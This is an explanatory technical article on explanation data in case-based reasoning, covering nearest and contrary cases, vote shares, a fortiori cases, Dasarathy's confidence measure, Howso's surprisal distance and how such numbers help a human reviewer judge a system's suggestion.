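# Explanation data in case-based reasoning: similar cases, contrary cases and conviction scores

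## How a case-based system suggests an action and what it can return with it

Case-based reasoning is an artificial intelligence method that handles a new situation by finding similar past situations and reusing what people did in them. Watson and Marir, in *Case-Based Reasoning*, say Roger Schank's group at Yale University built the first such systems in the early 1980s, drawing on research on human memory. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks before. If the two patients have similar symptoms, and not just similar hair colour, the physician can start from the earlier diagnosis and treatment.

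A case-based system can show the past cases it used to the person who has to approve its suggestion. It can also return numbers, such as the distance to the nearest past case that ended in a different action, or a score for how unusual the present situation is. These cases and numbers are called explanation data. Their practical value depends on whether they help that person tell a right suggestion from a wrong one.

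### From past cases to one suggestion

A case is a stored record of a past situation. It consists of a context, which describes the situation, and an action, which is what somebody did about it or found. In a hospital, the context might hold a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and the action might be a treatment. The collection of cases is called the case base, and a new situation for which nobody has chosen an action yet is called the query.

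*Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) treats the outcome as a further part of a case. However, *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) reports that most systems record only the problem and the final solution, implicitly assuming that the solution worked. A reviewer who sees that five similar patients received the same drug therefore learns what doctors prescribed, but not necessarily whether it helped.

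To find similar cases the system needs a distance, a number that is small when two contexts are alike. The usual recipe compares the contexts feature by feature and then combines the results, with heavier weights on the features that matter more. For a query q and a case c, one common version is

d(q, c) = √( w₁(q₁ − c₁)² + w₂(q₂ − c₂)² + … )

where each w is the weight of a feature. An expert can set the weights, or the system can learn them from data.

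These choices greatly affect the result. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 2,000 dollars in income and by three years in their present jobs. With equal weights of 1 and income in dollars, the distance between them is about 2,000.002, so the years in the job have almost no effect. With income in thousands of dollars, the distance is about 3.6, and the job counts for more than the income. Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019), in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this problem by multiplying the differences instead of adding them. A change of units then multiplies every distance by the same factor and doesn't change the order of the cases. But an exact match on any one feature would make the whole distance zero, so they replace each plain difference with the expected difference, given the error in both values. Two readings of 100, each with a standard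 deviation of 10, are then about 11.3 apart instead of 0.

Once it has the distances, the system retrieves either the k nearest cases, with k chosen by the designer, or every case within a set distance. If the retrieved cases all have the same action, the system suggests it. If their actions differ, the system can take a vote, often giving closer cases more weight. When the action is a quantity, such as a dose or a speed, the system can take an average.

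*Explainable and Automated Decisions in Computer-Based Reasoning Systems*, a United States patent by Hazard, Fusting and Resnick (2022), illustrates the arithmetic with nine invented cases. They filed it in November 2018 for the company Diveplane, which has been called Howso since September 2023. Five of the nine retrieved cases have action A, at distances of 1.1, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.9 from the query. Three have action B, at 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6, and one has action C, at 1.2. A, B and C could be turning left, continuing straight and turning right, as in the patent's driving examples.

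| Action | Distances of its cases | Share by count | Share by inverse distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.9 | 55.6% | 54.7% |
| B | 1.2, 1.5, 1.6 | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| C | 1.2 | 11.1% | 12.7% |

In the last column, each case is weighted by 1 divided by its distance. An action's share is the sum of its cases' weights divided by the total for all nine cases. For A the sum is about 3.58 and the total is about 6.54, which gives 54.7%. The inventors call both kinds of share action probabilities. A has the largest share by either method, so the system suggests A.

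A share of votes is only loosely a probability, because it changes with k, the number of cases retrieved. If the system had retrieved only the three nearest cases for the same query, A, B and C would have had one vote each. With the six nearest, A would have had four votes, or 67%. With nine, it has 56%. Hazard and his co-authors acknowledge in their 2019 paper that a small k lets a few odd cases sway the result, while a large k brings in cases that belong with some other action.

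Case-based reasoning relies on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report that this holds in many real-world domains, but they cite several researchers who doubt that the most similar case is always the most useful. In design, for instance, the solution from the most similar case may be impossible to adapt to the new problem.

Retrieval and voting are part of a longer cycle, which Aamodt and Plaza divide into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. The system retrieves similar cases and reuses their solution, perhaps with changes. Somebody then tests the proposed solution, by trying it or asking an expert, and revises it if it fails. Finally, the system retains the experience as a new case. In a medical example from Pradeep and colleagues, the system finds patients with similar histories, adapts a treatment that worked for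 one of them, monitors the new patient's reaction, and stores the result. Watson and Marir observed that the cycle rarely ran without people, since many tools only retrieved and reused cases and left the revising to whoever managed the case base. A reviewer uses explanation data after the system has reused a solution and before anyone has tested it.

The nine cases above hardly qualify as cases by the standards of Aamodt and Plaza, who expect a case to have some richness and internal structure. They say that a list of feature values with a class attached is not a typical case. CASEY, an early system for heart failure, also stored the causal explanation behind each diagnosis. Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2025), however, say in *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* that "k-nearest neighbours", "case-based reasoning" and "instance-based learning" describe much the same algorithms, and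 that the choice of term depends on what the writer wants to emphasise. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters to a reviewer, because a doctor can check a stored causal explanation against her patient and would find much less to dispute in a row of numbers and a letter.

### The procedure in the patent

The patent describes the steps before and after the vote, from when a request arrives to when a machine or a person acts on it.

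The request contains the query's context, for example the sensor readings of a self-driving car. The system looks for candidate cases, which may be a fixed number of the nearest cases, a percentage of the case base, or all the cases within some distance. It can also search outwards from the query until the cases become sparse. It then chooses a suggested action by one of the methods above. A stricter variant does nothing unless all the candidate cases agree, which the nine cases do not. Next the system calculates the explanation data and compares one or more of its measures with a threshold. Depending on the result, the system either carries out the action without further review or passes the suggestion and the evidence to a human operator, who can go ahead with the suggested action, choose a different one or do nothing.

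Hazard and colleagues mention 25%, 50% and 90% as possible thresholds for the action probability. At 50% the car in the example would do A by itself, on the strength of a 54.7% share. At 90% it would ask. The same evidence leads to opposite treatment, then, and where to put the line is a decision for whoever runs the system. (What such a line does to the people behind it is a matter for reports from working systems.)

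The explanation data in the patent include:

- the most similar cases, each with its own conviction score if wanted;
- action probabilities, as in the table above;
- the distance to the next most similar cases once the system has left out the closest ones;
- contrary cases, meaning real past cases with a different action, and their distances from the query;
- archetype cases, which share the suggested action and lie farthest from the cases with other actions;
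- feature ranges, which flag any value in the query that falls outside the values in nearby cases;
- feature residuals, the typical errors when the system predicts a stored value from the other cases;
- regional complexity, a measure of how varied or hard to predict the nearby cases are;
- fractal dimensionality, which counts the ever smaller boxes needed to cover the nearby cases;
- feature prediction contributions, or how much each feature matters to the prediction;
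- conviction and other certainty scores, single numbers for how far to rely on the suggestion;
- conviction ratios, which compare a feature's conviction near the query with its conviction elsewhere.

Contrary cases are cases that really happened. The inventors call them "counterfactual cases", which makes them easy to confuse with synthetic counterfactuals, which are made-up variants of the query that would receive a different action.

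The direction of the threshold depends on the measure. A high certainty score or a long distance to the nearest contrary case counts in favour of acting automatically, while a large residual counts against it. Feature contributions can also be used to catch decisions that rely on a forbidden factor. In the patent's example, the operators of a loan system have ruled out height as a factor, and the system shows a person any decision in which height contributed more than a set amount.

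Several patents in the same family cover different versions of the procedure. The earliest, *Explainable and automated decisions in computer-based reasoning systems* (reproduced by the patent-information service RPX), applies the threshold to a certainty score. The system removes the suggested case from the case base, adds it back, and measures how much information the case distorts. The claims of the 2022 patent instead apply the threshold to distances to cases outside the immediate neighbourhood, to contrary cases or to archetypes. A later continuation with the same title (Hazard, Resnick and Fusting, 2024) lists much the same explanation data and adds a contribution ratio.

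The patent text is not evidence that the procedure works. A patent describes a method and claims rights over it, and an examiner compares it with earlier inventions but doesn't measure how often its suggestions are right. The statement that a system "may be confident" above some threshold describes a design intention. In the wider field, too, Gates and Leake found in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* that researchers had done little to assess how well explanations of the case-based reasoning process perform.

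### Three questions for a reviewer

An operator who sees "A, 54.7%" on a screen may want to know why the system chose A, how unusual the current situation is, or how likely A is to be wrong. These questions are easy to confuse, and an answer to one can be a poor answer to the others.

Why the system chose A is the easiest question to answer. The system can report that five of the nine retrieved cases had that action, show those cases, and list the features that made them close. In a nearest-neighbour system, this is a true account of the calculation, not an explanation made up afterwards. But it is just as true when the suggestion is bad. If someone entered the wrong action in three of the five cases, the system will still accurately show that its suggestion came from them, and a reviewer will discover the mistake only by spotting the bad entries.

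A system can measure how unusual a situation is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability (−ln p), which is higher for rarer events. A fair coin comes up heads with probability 0.5, so heads has a surprisal of about 0.69. If a coin comes up heads 99 times in 100, heads has a surprisal of about 0.01 and tails about 4.6. The surprisals of independent events add up, so ten heads in a row from the fair coin have a surprisal of about 6.9. Diveplane built its conviction score on surprisal. The score is the expected surprisal divided by the observed surprisal, so a value below 1 means that something is more surprising than expected.

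The fair coin also shows how surprise differs from error. An ordinary toss is not unusual, yet anyone who predicts heads will be wrong half the time. Hazard and colleagues use the coin to illustrate uncertainty that more data cannot remove, although they add that high-speed cameras and a physics simulation might make even a coin predictable. Some situations in a case base are likewise familiar but hard to predict, because the records leave out whatever decided them. A situation can also be unusual but easy to predict. A car may meet a lorry in a colour that no stored case contains, but a red light will still mean stop. In the patent, the inventors nevertheless offer one form of conviction as a proxy for the accuracy of a prediction, but only tests on data can show whether it is a good one.

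Somebody about to approve a suggestion most needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. The system's stated confidence is a reliable guide to this if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of suggestions that prove right. For example, about 80 in 100 of the suggestions given with 80% confidence should be right. The 54.7% for action A is calibrated only if, over many queries with a similar share, about 55 in 100 of the suggested actions turn out to be correct. Dividing one sum of inverse distances by another doesn't guarantee this, so somebody has to check by counting how many of those suggestions were correct.

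A reviewer needs more than calibration, however. A system that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every suggestion is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which suggestions to doubt. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means the reviewer accepts the suggestions that are right and rejects those that are wrong. If 80 of 100 suggestions are right, a reviewer who accepts them all catches none of the 20 errors, and one who rejects 40 at random will on average throw out 32 good suggestions to catch 8 bad ones. Explanation data has to help the reviewer separate right suggestions from wrong ones better than either of these strategies does.

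## What the most similar past cases show

A reviewer can naturally start with the cases most similar to the query, because the system derived its suggestion from them. In the patent's example, action A wins with 55.6% of the vote by count and 54.7% by inverse distance, but it is unclear how much weight a reviewer should give this lead.

### Vote shares and the chance of being right

Inverse distance is one of a family of weightings. Cunningham (2008), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Mechanisms for Case-Based Reasoning*, gives each case a vote of 1/dⁿ, where d is its distance from the query and n is normally 1. A larger n reduces the influence of more distant cases. With n = 2, the shares in the example barely change, to 54.2%, 31.5% and 14.3%, because the nine distances are so similar.

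In other examples the weighting matters a lot. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) describes a system that judges from three past cases whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. Two of the cases were over the limit, each with a similarity of 0.4 to the query, and one was under it, with a similarity of 0.75. "Over the limit" gets 67% of the votes by count, but only 52% when the votes are weighted by similarity (0.80 against 0.75). Cummins and Bridge warn that an explanation that hides such a close vote is misleading and may be dangerous in some domains.

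Inverse distance also gives near-duplicates very large weight. If the single C case lay at a distance of 0.01 instead of 1.2, its share would rise from 12.7% to 94.6%.

There are two reasons not to read 55.6% as the probability that A is right. First, nine cases are a small sample. Even if all nine matched the query exactly and were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of A would run from about 21% to 86%. Second, the nine cases are only the closest available, not exact matches, so the share of A among them may differ from the share in situations just like the present one.

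When the action is a quantity, Hazard and colleagues give the probability that the suggested value is within some tolerance of the correct one. For example, a suggested value of 250 might have a 67% probability of being within 5 of the correct value. This probability also comes from the spread of the retrieved cases, so it has the same weaknesses.

### What the theory guarantees

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published the best-known guarantee in 1967. It applies to the simplest system, which copies the action of the single nearest case. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any rule using the same features could achieve. If there are two possible actions and the case base grows without limit, the simple system's error rate settles at a value between R* and 2R*(1 − R*). This limit is therefore at most twice the lowest achievable rate.

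Suppose 90% of all situations with exactly the query's features call for A and 10% call for B. The best rule always suggests A and is wrong 10% of the time. In a vast case base, the nearest case is practically identical to the query, so its action is like a second draw from the same 90:10 mixture. The system is wrong whenever the two draws differ, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Other queries have other mixtures, and if r is the best rule's error rate for a given query, the system's is 2r(1 − r). Because this curve bends downwards, the system's average error rate over all queries cannot exceed the value of the formula at R*.

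Cover and Hart needed conditions on the data, such as the probability of each action changing smoothly from one context to the next. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs that don't need these conditions, one of which Devroye credits to Stone. Similarly, for voting, if k, the number of voters, grows with the case base but more slowly, the vote share approaches the true probability of each action and the error rate approaches R*.

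A case base may have to be very large before its most similar case is close to the query. If a query has ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, a case base needs about ten million cases to contain, on average, one that lies within 0.1 of the query on every feature. The theorem also assumes that the stored cases and the query come independently from the same source. This assumption fails if a hospital's patients have changed since it built the case base, or if it has stored the same patient forty times.

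Even where the conditions hold, the bound has limited use for somebody reviewing one suggestion. It applies to the average error over all queries, so a system that is wrong 2% of the time overall may be wrong half the time for some rare kind of patient. Nobody knows R* in practice. The theorem also defines an "error" as a disagreement with the action that would have been recorded, so if the doctors who supplied the cases all prescribed the wrong drug, the best possible rule by that definition is the one that predicts their prescriptions.

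### How similarity misleads

The nearest case can change with the distance formula, even when the cases stay the same. This matters because the discussion so far relies on the assumption that a small distance means a relevant case. Cunningham compares three points, A = (1, 1), B = (5, 1) and C = (4, 4). If the distance is the sum of the differences, B is 4 from A and C is 6. With the ordinary straight-line distance, the figures are 4 and 4.24. If the formula cubes the differences and takes the cube root of their sum, B is still 4 from A but C is only 3.78, so C becomes the nearest neighbour.

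Scaling causes similar trouble, as in the loan example with incomes in dollars and in thousands of dollars. A common remedy is to rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. This removes the units but makes the result depend on extreme cases. If the highest income in a case base is 200,000 dollars, adding an applicant who earns 10 million makes every difference in income among the others 50 times smaller.

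Irrelevant features can prevent a system from retrieving the most useful case. Suppose that only one of two features affects the outcome. One stored case differs from the query by 0.1 on the relevant feature and by 0.6 on the irrelevant one, so its Euclidean distance is 0.61. Another differs by 0.5 and 0.1, so its distance is 0.51. The system retrieves the second case, although the first is much closer on the relevant feature. Feature weights can correct this if somebody knows the right ones, but they may vary from query to query. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) uses the example of blood alcohol. Body weight normally affects the reading, but it makes no difference for somebody who has drunk nothing.

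Adding features, even relevant ones, creates another problem because it makes the distances between cases more alike. With many independent features, a large difference on one tends to be offset by a small difference on another. If each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random cases is 118% of the average for one feature, 26% for 20 and 12% for 100.

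Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a formal version of this in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. If the variance of the distances, relative to their average size, shrinks to zero as features are added, then the distance to the farthest case approaches the distance to the nearest. The theorem even covers some data in which every feature is correlated with every other. In their simulations with a million random points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest when there was one feature, but only four times as far away when there were 20. They also found the effect in real data. For 15% of the queries to a collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours, at least half the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one.

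Beyer and colleagues found that the nearest cases can stay distinct from the rest even when there are many features. This happens if the data vary in only a few underlying ways, or if they form tight clusters and the query falls inside one. In a cluster, it makes sense to look at the whole group, since the order of cases within it means little. They advise comparing the distance to the nearest case with the distance to an average one. The nine cases in the patent lie between 1.1 and 1.9 from the query. They are close if a case picked at random would typically lie at 40, but "most similar" overstates how close they are if it would typically lie at 2.0.

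The last problem is that the stored actions may have been mistakes. Voting deals well with occasional random errors. Suppose there are two possible actions, the right one is always clear from the context, and 10% of the records have the wrong one. A system that copies the nearest case is then wrong 10% of the time. Voting among three cases reduces this to 2.8%, and voting among nine reduces it to below 0.1%. Voting offers no protection when people made the same mistake for the same reason. If every doctor on a ward followed the same outdated guideline, all nine cases will agree and the display will show 100%.

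Designers can also clean the case base beforehand. Wilson (1972) analysed a nearest-neighbour rule that edits the stored cases before using them. In the version Cummins and Bridge describe, an algorithm deletes a case when most of its neighbours have a different action. They point out that it may also delete cases that are correct but unusual. A reviewer with an unusual patient would then lose the records she needs, and the remaining cases would look more unanimous than the hospital's experience was. Cleaning also doesn't fix a mistake that many doctors shared, because the wrong cases have neighbours that are wrong in the same way, and it may even delete the case of the one doctor who got it right.

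### How Howso chooses and weights cases

The 2025 paper from Howso tries to solve several of these problems by measuring distance as surprisal. For a numerical feature, Hazard and colleagues divide the difference between two values by a "deviation", which is roughly how far apart two values can be and still serve as substitutes for each other. They suggest about a centimetre for human height, given posture, shoes and rounding. The units then cancel out. A correction allows for the uncertainty in the values, and a constant of 1.5 comes off at the end so that identical values have a surprisal of zero. If x is the difference divided by the deviation, the formula is

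surprisal = x + ½e⁻ˣ(3 + x) − 1.5

The system adds up the surprisals of all the features and gives the case a weight of e^(−total). The results below use height as the only feature and a deviation of one centimetre.

| Difference in height | Surprisal | Weight of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 cm | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 3 cm | 1.65 | 0.19 |
| 5 cm | 3.53 | 0.03 |

A difference within the normal uncertainty therefore reduces a case's influence only slightly, while a larger one quickly makes that influence negligible. To deal with irrelevant features, the system multiplies each feature's surprisal by the estimated probability that the feature is informative about the action. If that probability is close to zero, the feature adds almost nothing to the sum.

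The designer doesn't have to fix the number of cases either. The system takes cases in order of increasing surprisal and stops when the next one would add a marginal probability below a threshold (by default 1/e³, or about 5%). Hazard and colleagues call these the influential cases, and their weights determine the vote or the average. Treating the nine distances in the patent as surprisals would give A 54.3%, B 32.3% and C 13.4%, much the same as before.

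This is a more principled way to choose cases than using a fixed k and hand-picked weights. However, the system estimates the deviations and feature probabilities from the case base, so any gaps or shared mistakes in the cases will affect those estimates. In the paper, a case's weight is the probability that the case is informative about the query, and an informative case can still contain the wrong action.

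A reviewer should also know whether the screen lists similar cases or influential cases. In the Howso paper, "similar cases" are a fixed number of the closest cases, whereas influential cases are the ones that determined the prediction. If the system used four cases and the screen shows ten similar ones, six of those ten did not contribute to the prediction.

### Leaving out the closest cases

A close match can be due to luck. Suppose the three stored cases nearest to a self-driving car's present situation are almost identical to it, but were all recorded within a second of each other on the same drive. The distance to the nearest case is tiny, but the car has been in this situation only once before.

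The "excluding cases" measure in Hazard and colleagues' patent can show this. The system sets aside the cases closest to the query and measures the distance to the nearest remaining case. It can choose which cases to set aside in the same ways it selects candidate cases, for instance by taking a fixed number. A short distance counts in favour of acting without review.

In the nine-case example, leaving out the three closest cases moves the nearest distance from 1.1 to 1.4, so the system didn't depend on a single match. Leaving out all nine would show how far away the tenth case is. A distance of 2.0 would mean that the system has plenty of cases of this kind, while 6.0 would mean that the nine are isolated and that a slightly different query might have had no similar cases to draw on.

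The measure reflects only how much experience there is, not what people did. Cases can be packed tightly around a query even when half of them are marked A and half B. The measure is also only as good as the distance used to compute it. With many features, the next cases will always seem almost as close as the nearest ones, for the reason Beyer and colleagues gave, so a threshold that works for five features can't simply be reused for fifty.

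A single distance can also hide one unusual value among many ordinary ones. A 97-year-old patient may match a group of middle-aged patients on 30 test results and so have a small distance to each of them. The patent's feature-range check would flag the patient's age. Knowing that no similar patient was over 60 is more useful to a doctor than knowing that the distance is 1.3.

### When a less similar case is better evidence

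Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, argued that the nearest case may not be the best one to show. They proposed showing cases that lie between the query and the boundary where the suggested action would change. Dónal Doyle's thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, describes the result as an a fortiori argument, in which a conclusion that held in a weaker case should hold all the more in a stronger one.

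For example, a system might judge whether a man is over the drink-driving limit. The three invented men below drank for the same length of time and ate the same meal.

| | Weight | Units of alcohol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 75 kg | 8 | Over (suggested) |
| Nearest case | 74 kg | 8.5 | Over |
| More marginal case | 85 kg | 7 | Over |

The nearest case is a good match, but it leaves some doubt. That man was slightly lighter than the man in the query and had drunk slightly more, so he could have been just over the limit while the man in the query is just under it. The more marginal case removes this doubt because that man was over the limit even though he was heavier than the man in the query and had drunk less, both of which should have lowered his reading.

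Legal theorists have made the principle precise. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, 2025) divides the factors in a case into those that favour a decision and those that oppose it. A past decision binds a new case if the new case has every favourable factor of the old one and no opposing factor that the old one lacked. If a judge has granted bail to someone with strong local ties, no risk of reoffending and no record of turning up for trial, she should also grant it to someone who differs only in having such a record.

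The argument requires knowing which outcome each factor supports. In the method of Doyle and colleagues, an expert draws a curve for each combination of feature and outcome, so five features and two outcomes require ten curves. Each curve shows how useful a past case is as support when its value is higher or lower than the query's. Cummins and Bridge tried to avoid this work. Their KLEOR methods find the nearest case with a different outcome, which is a contrary case, and then find the case most similar to that contrary case that has the suggested outcome. Two stricter versions also check that this second case lies between the query and the contrary case, either in overall similarity or feature by feature.

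The test data came from 127 people who had taken a breath test in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005. Over 100 random splits of the data, with 42 queries in each, the three KLEOR versions found no suitable case for 20%, 24% and 41% of the queries and fell back on the nearest case with the same outcome. The method with expert curves fell back for only 5%, and it chose the same case as any given KLEOR version only 4% to 6% of the time. The choice of best supporting case evidently depends on the method as well as the data. KLEOR's choices may also fall short of an a fortiori argument, since a case can lie between two others in overall similarity and still have stronger grounds than the query on one important feature.

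Recording errors are particularly harmful here. Suppose somebody who weighs 90 kg and drank two units was recorded as over the limit by mistake. That record would look like the strongest a fortiori case in the whole collection. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that wrongly recorded cases tend to be near the edges of their group, where their methods search. They add that KLEOR is more exposed to this problem because it picks the most marginal case that qualifies. The expert's curves reduce the risk by giving less credit to cases that are very far from the query.

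Doyle and colleagues wanted convincing cases, and an expert preferred the more marginal case to the nearest one in eight of nine comparisons. But the search considers only cases that share the suggested outcome, so a reviewer never sees the strongest case against the suggestion. The same collection might contain a 70 kg man who drank nine units and was under the limit. By the same reasoning, his case would show that the man in the query is under the limit too. If the collection contains both his case and the one supporting the suggestion, either one of the records is wrong or something unrecorded matters, such as a person's metabolism. A single a fortiori case is therefore strong evidence only if nobody can find a comparable one with the opposite outcome.

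### Cases used for the suggestion and cases found afterwards

In a nearest-neighbour system, the voting cases cause the suggestion, which anyone can confirm by deleting some of them and rerunning the vote. In the example, removing two of the five A cases without replacing them would leave A and B tied at three votes each. An a fortiori case comes from the same system but may not have voted. Cummins and Bridge concede this but don't consider it a major loss of fidelity.

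The gap is wider when the suggestion comes from another kind of model. Nugent and Cunningham built a system that finds past cases to accompany the output of a neural network, whose calculations are too complicated for a person to follow. Their network estimated blood alcohol from a person's weight, sex, meal, drinking time and units of alcohol. To explain an estimate, the system changes the query's features one at a time and runs the network again after each change. It fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the query. The size of each coefficient shows how sensitive the network is to that feature around this query. The system uses these sizes as feature weights to retrieve the nearest case from the network's training data.

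In one example, the network estimated a reading of 26 for a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units in 200 minutes. The retrieved case was that of a 70 kg man with a reading of 21 after 9.6 units in 270 minutes. According to an automatically written note, the longer time and the smaller amount both lowered the second man's reading.

This case provides a check on the estimate of 26 from outside the network, because somebody measured its reading of 21 in a real person. The system chose the case by its features, without requiring its reading to be close to the estimate, so a retrieved reading of 60 would have been a warning. The case can't prove why the network produced its estimate. The network didn't retrieve the case to make the estimate, and deleting it from the training data might have changed the result very little. In a nearest-neighbour system, the voting cases do prove where the suggestion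 came from, but they can't provide the same check, because the suggestion is by definition the outcome that most of them share.

The check is not fully independent, however, because the feature weights come from the network. If the network has wrongly learned to ignore meals, the search will ignore them too. It could then match a man who has just eaten a full meal with one who drank on an empty stomach, and the difference would not appear in the note.

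## What the distance to the nearest contrary case shows

A contrary case is more useful for finding a mistake than the cases that won the vote. If a very similar situation ended in a different action, the reviewer has a reason to hesitate. *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)* (Dasarathy, 1995) turns the distance to the closest contrary case into a measure of confidence. The user decides whether the suggestion is acceptable by comparing this confidence with a threshold they set.

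### Dasarathy's measure

Let a be the distance from the query to the nearest case with the suggested action, and b the distance to the nearest contrary case. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, gives Dasarathy's measure as

confidence = 1 − a/b

The confidence equals 1 when the query exactly matches a stored case and 0 when the two cases are equally far away. In the nine-case example, a is 1.1 and b is 1.2, so the confidence is 0.08, even though A has 54.7% of the weighted vote. The other seven cases don't affect it. The formula suits a system that copies the nearest case. In a system that takes a vote, the winning action may differ from the nearest case's action, and the confidence can then be negative.

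Dasarathy illustrated the measure with the classic Iris data, measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The table below applies the formula to three of these flowers. Each in turn is the query, the other 149 flowers are the case base, and the system suggests the species of the flower nearest to the query.

| Sepal length and width, petal length and width (cm) | True species | Suggested species | a | b | Confidence |
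|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2 | setosa | setosa | 0.10 | 2.09 | 0.95 |
| 6.7, 3.0, 5.0, 1.7 | versicolor | versicolor | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 5.9, 3.2, 4.8, 1.8 | versicolor | virginica | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a botanist would check the second and third flowers and catch the mistake. With a threshold of 0.3, she would check only the second, where the suggestion was right, and miss the wrong suggestion for the third. Three hand-picked flowers can't show how often either outcome occurs, but they do show that a higher score doesn't always mean a better suggestion.

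A value of 0.47 also doesn't mean a 47% chance of being right. Some researchers have argued that the measure at least estimates a quantity that rises with that chance. Dalitz doubts their argument because it treats the average of a ratio as equal to the ratio of the averages, and the two generally differ. If a is always 1 and b is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the average of a/b is 0.67, but the average of a divided by the average of b is 0.5. The ratio of the two distances has still remained popular, and it also appears in the trust score and in some versions of conformal prediction.

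### How far the query can move

The two distances do support one firm conclusion, about small changes to the query. Suppose the system copies the single nearest case and its distance is a true metric. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

Now let the query move by a distance m, perhaps because somebody corrects a reading. The agreeing case that was a away is now at most a + m away. Every contrary case was at least b away, so it is now at least b − m away. An agreeing case is certain to stay the nearest if a + m is less than b − m, which means

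m < (b − a)/2

The suggestion therefore can't change if the query moves by less than half the gap between the two distances. In the nine-case example, that is (1.2 − 1.1)/2, or 0.05. In *Class Conditional Nearest Neighbor for Large Margin Instance Selection*, Marchiori uses the whole gap, b − a, and calls it the "hypothesis margin".

The gap between a query and its nearest contrary case is useful to a reviewer who knows how accurate the readings are. If sensor errors can shift the query by at most 0.03, they did not produce the suggestion, but if they can shift it by 0.2, they may have. A wide gap guarantees only that the suggestion is stable. If a query is surrounded by forty records of the same bad treatment, the gap will be very wide and the suggestion will still be wrong.

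The figure of 0.05 is also a worst case, in which the query lies directly between the two stored cases. With straight-line distance, the query has to move at least (b² − a²)/(2D) before the contrary case is as close as the agreeing one, where D is the distance between those two cases. This minimum is 0.05 if D is 2.3, the largest value possible here, and 0.23 if D is 0.5. A system could calculate this minimum for every contrary case and report the smallest result, which would never be less than half the gap and would often be more.

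Neither figure applies to a vote. When nine cases vote by simple count, the result can change only if another case replaces one of the nine. Suppose A leads B by five votes to three and the tenth case is a B at a distance of 2.0. If the query moved by just over 0.05, that case could replace the A at 1.9, leaving A and B tied at four votes each. Even with a two-vote lead, then, the query may be able to move no farther before the result changes than it can under the single-nearest-case rule.

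The gap also depends on which cases the designers have kept. The first stage of Marchiori's method removes outliers, isolated cases and cases close to the boundary between actions to widen the margin. In her experiments, this improved the accuracy of the nearest-case rule. It would also make the nearest contrary case look farther away without adding any information about the query.

### Distances that break the guarantee

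Hazard and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their 2019 paper that their multiplied distance fails the triangle inequality. With two features, this distance is the square root of the product of the two differences. Suppose the query is at (1, 1), an A case is at (2, 2) and a B case is at (9, 9). The query is 1 from the A case and 8 from the B case, so half the gap between these distances is 3.5. If the query moves to (1, 9), it has moved a distance of √(0 × 8) = 0. But it is now 2.6 from the A case and 0 from the B case, so the suggestion changes from A to B.

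Their correction for uncertainty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each value has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same move is about 0.95 long, which is still far below 3.5, and the suggestion changes anyway.

The surprisal distance in the 2025 paper from Howso breaks the triangle inequality even when the deviations are constant, because its formula for numerical features subtracts 1.5. With a deviation of 1 cm, a height difference of 1 cm has a surprisal of 0.24 and a difference of 2 cm has a surprisal of 0.84, which is more than the 0.48 for two steps of 1 cm. Surprisal is therefore not a metric in this case, although Hazard and colleagues state that it is one when the deviations are constant, and approximately one locally when they vary smoothly.

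This makes the half-gap rule fail. Take a query of 170 cm, an A case at 168 cm and a B case at 173 cm. The surprisals are 0.84 and 1.65, so under the rule the suggestion should hold for any move below 0.41. Correcting the query to 171 cm moves it by only 0.24, but B becomes the nearer case. Leaving the 1.5 in restores the inequality, but then even a query that hasn't moved counts as having moved by 1.5. A reviewer who wants to know how robust a suggestion is would do better to have the system rerun the query with slightly different readings.

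### What counts as far

The threshold that Hazard and colleagues apply to this distance in their patent means little until somebody chooses a unit for it.

Dasarathy's measure in effect uses a as the unit of distance, so the confidence stays the same if every distance doubles. The drawback is that the confidence is 0.9 both when the two distances are 0.01 and 0.1 and when they are 10 and 100, although at the larger distances the query may be unlike anything in the case base. Dalitz therefore separates two reasons for withholding an answer. An "ambiguity reject" means that two actions have similar support, and a "distance reject" means that no case is close enough to support any action. Detecting a distance reject requires the actual distance.

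Using the largest distance as the unit also causes a problem, because a single outlier can change the score. Dalitz found this unit in the source code of Gamera, a program for recognising characters in scanned documents. Gamera divided the distance from the query to the nearest stored case by the distance to the farthest, subtracted the result from 1 and raised the answer to the tenth power. With a nearest case at 1.1 and a farthest case at 40, the score is 0.76. Adding a single case at 400 raises it to 0.97, although nothing near the query has changed.

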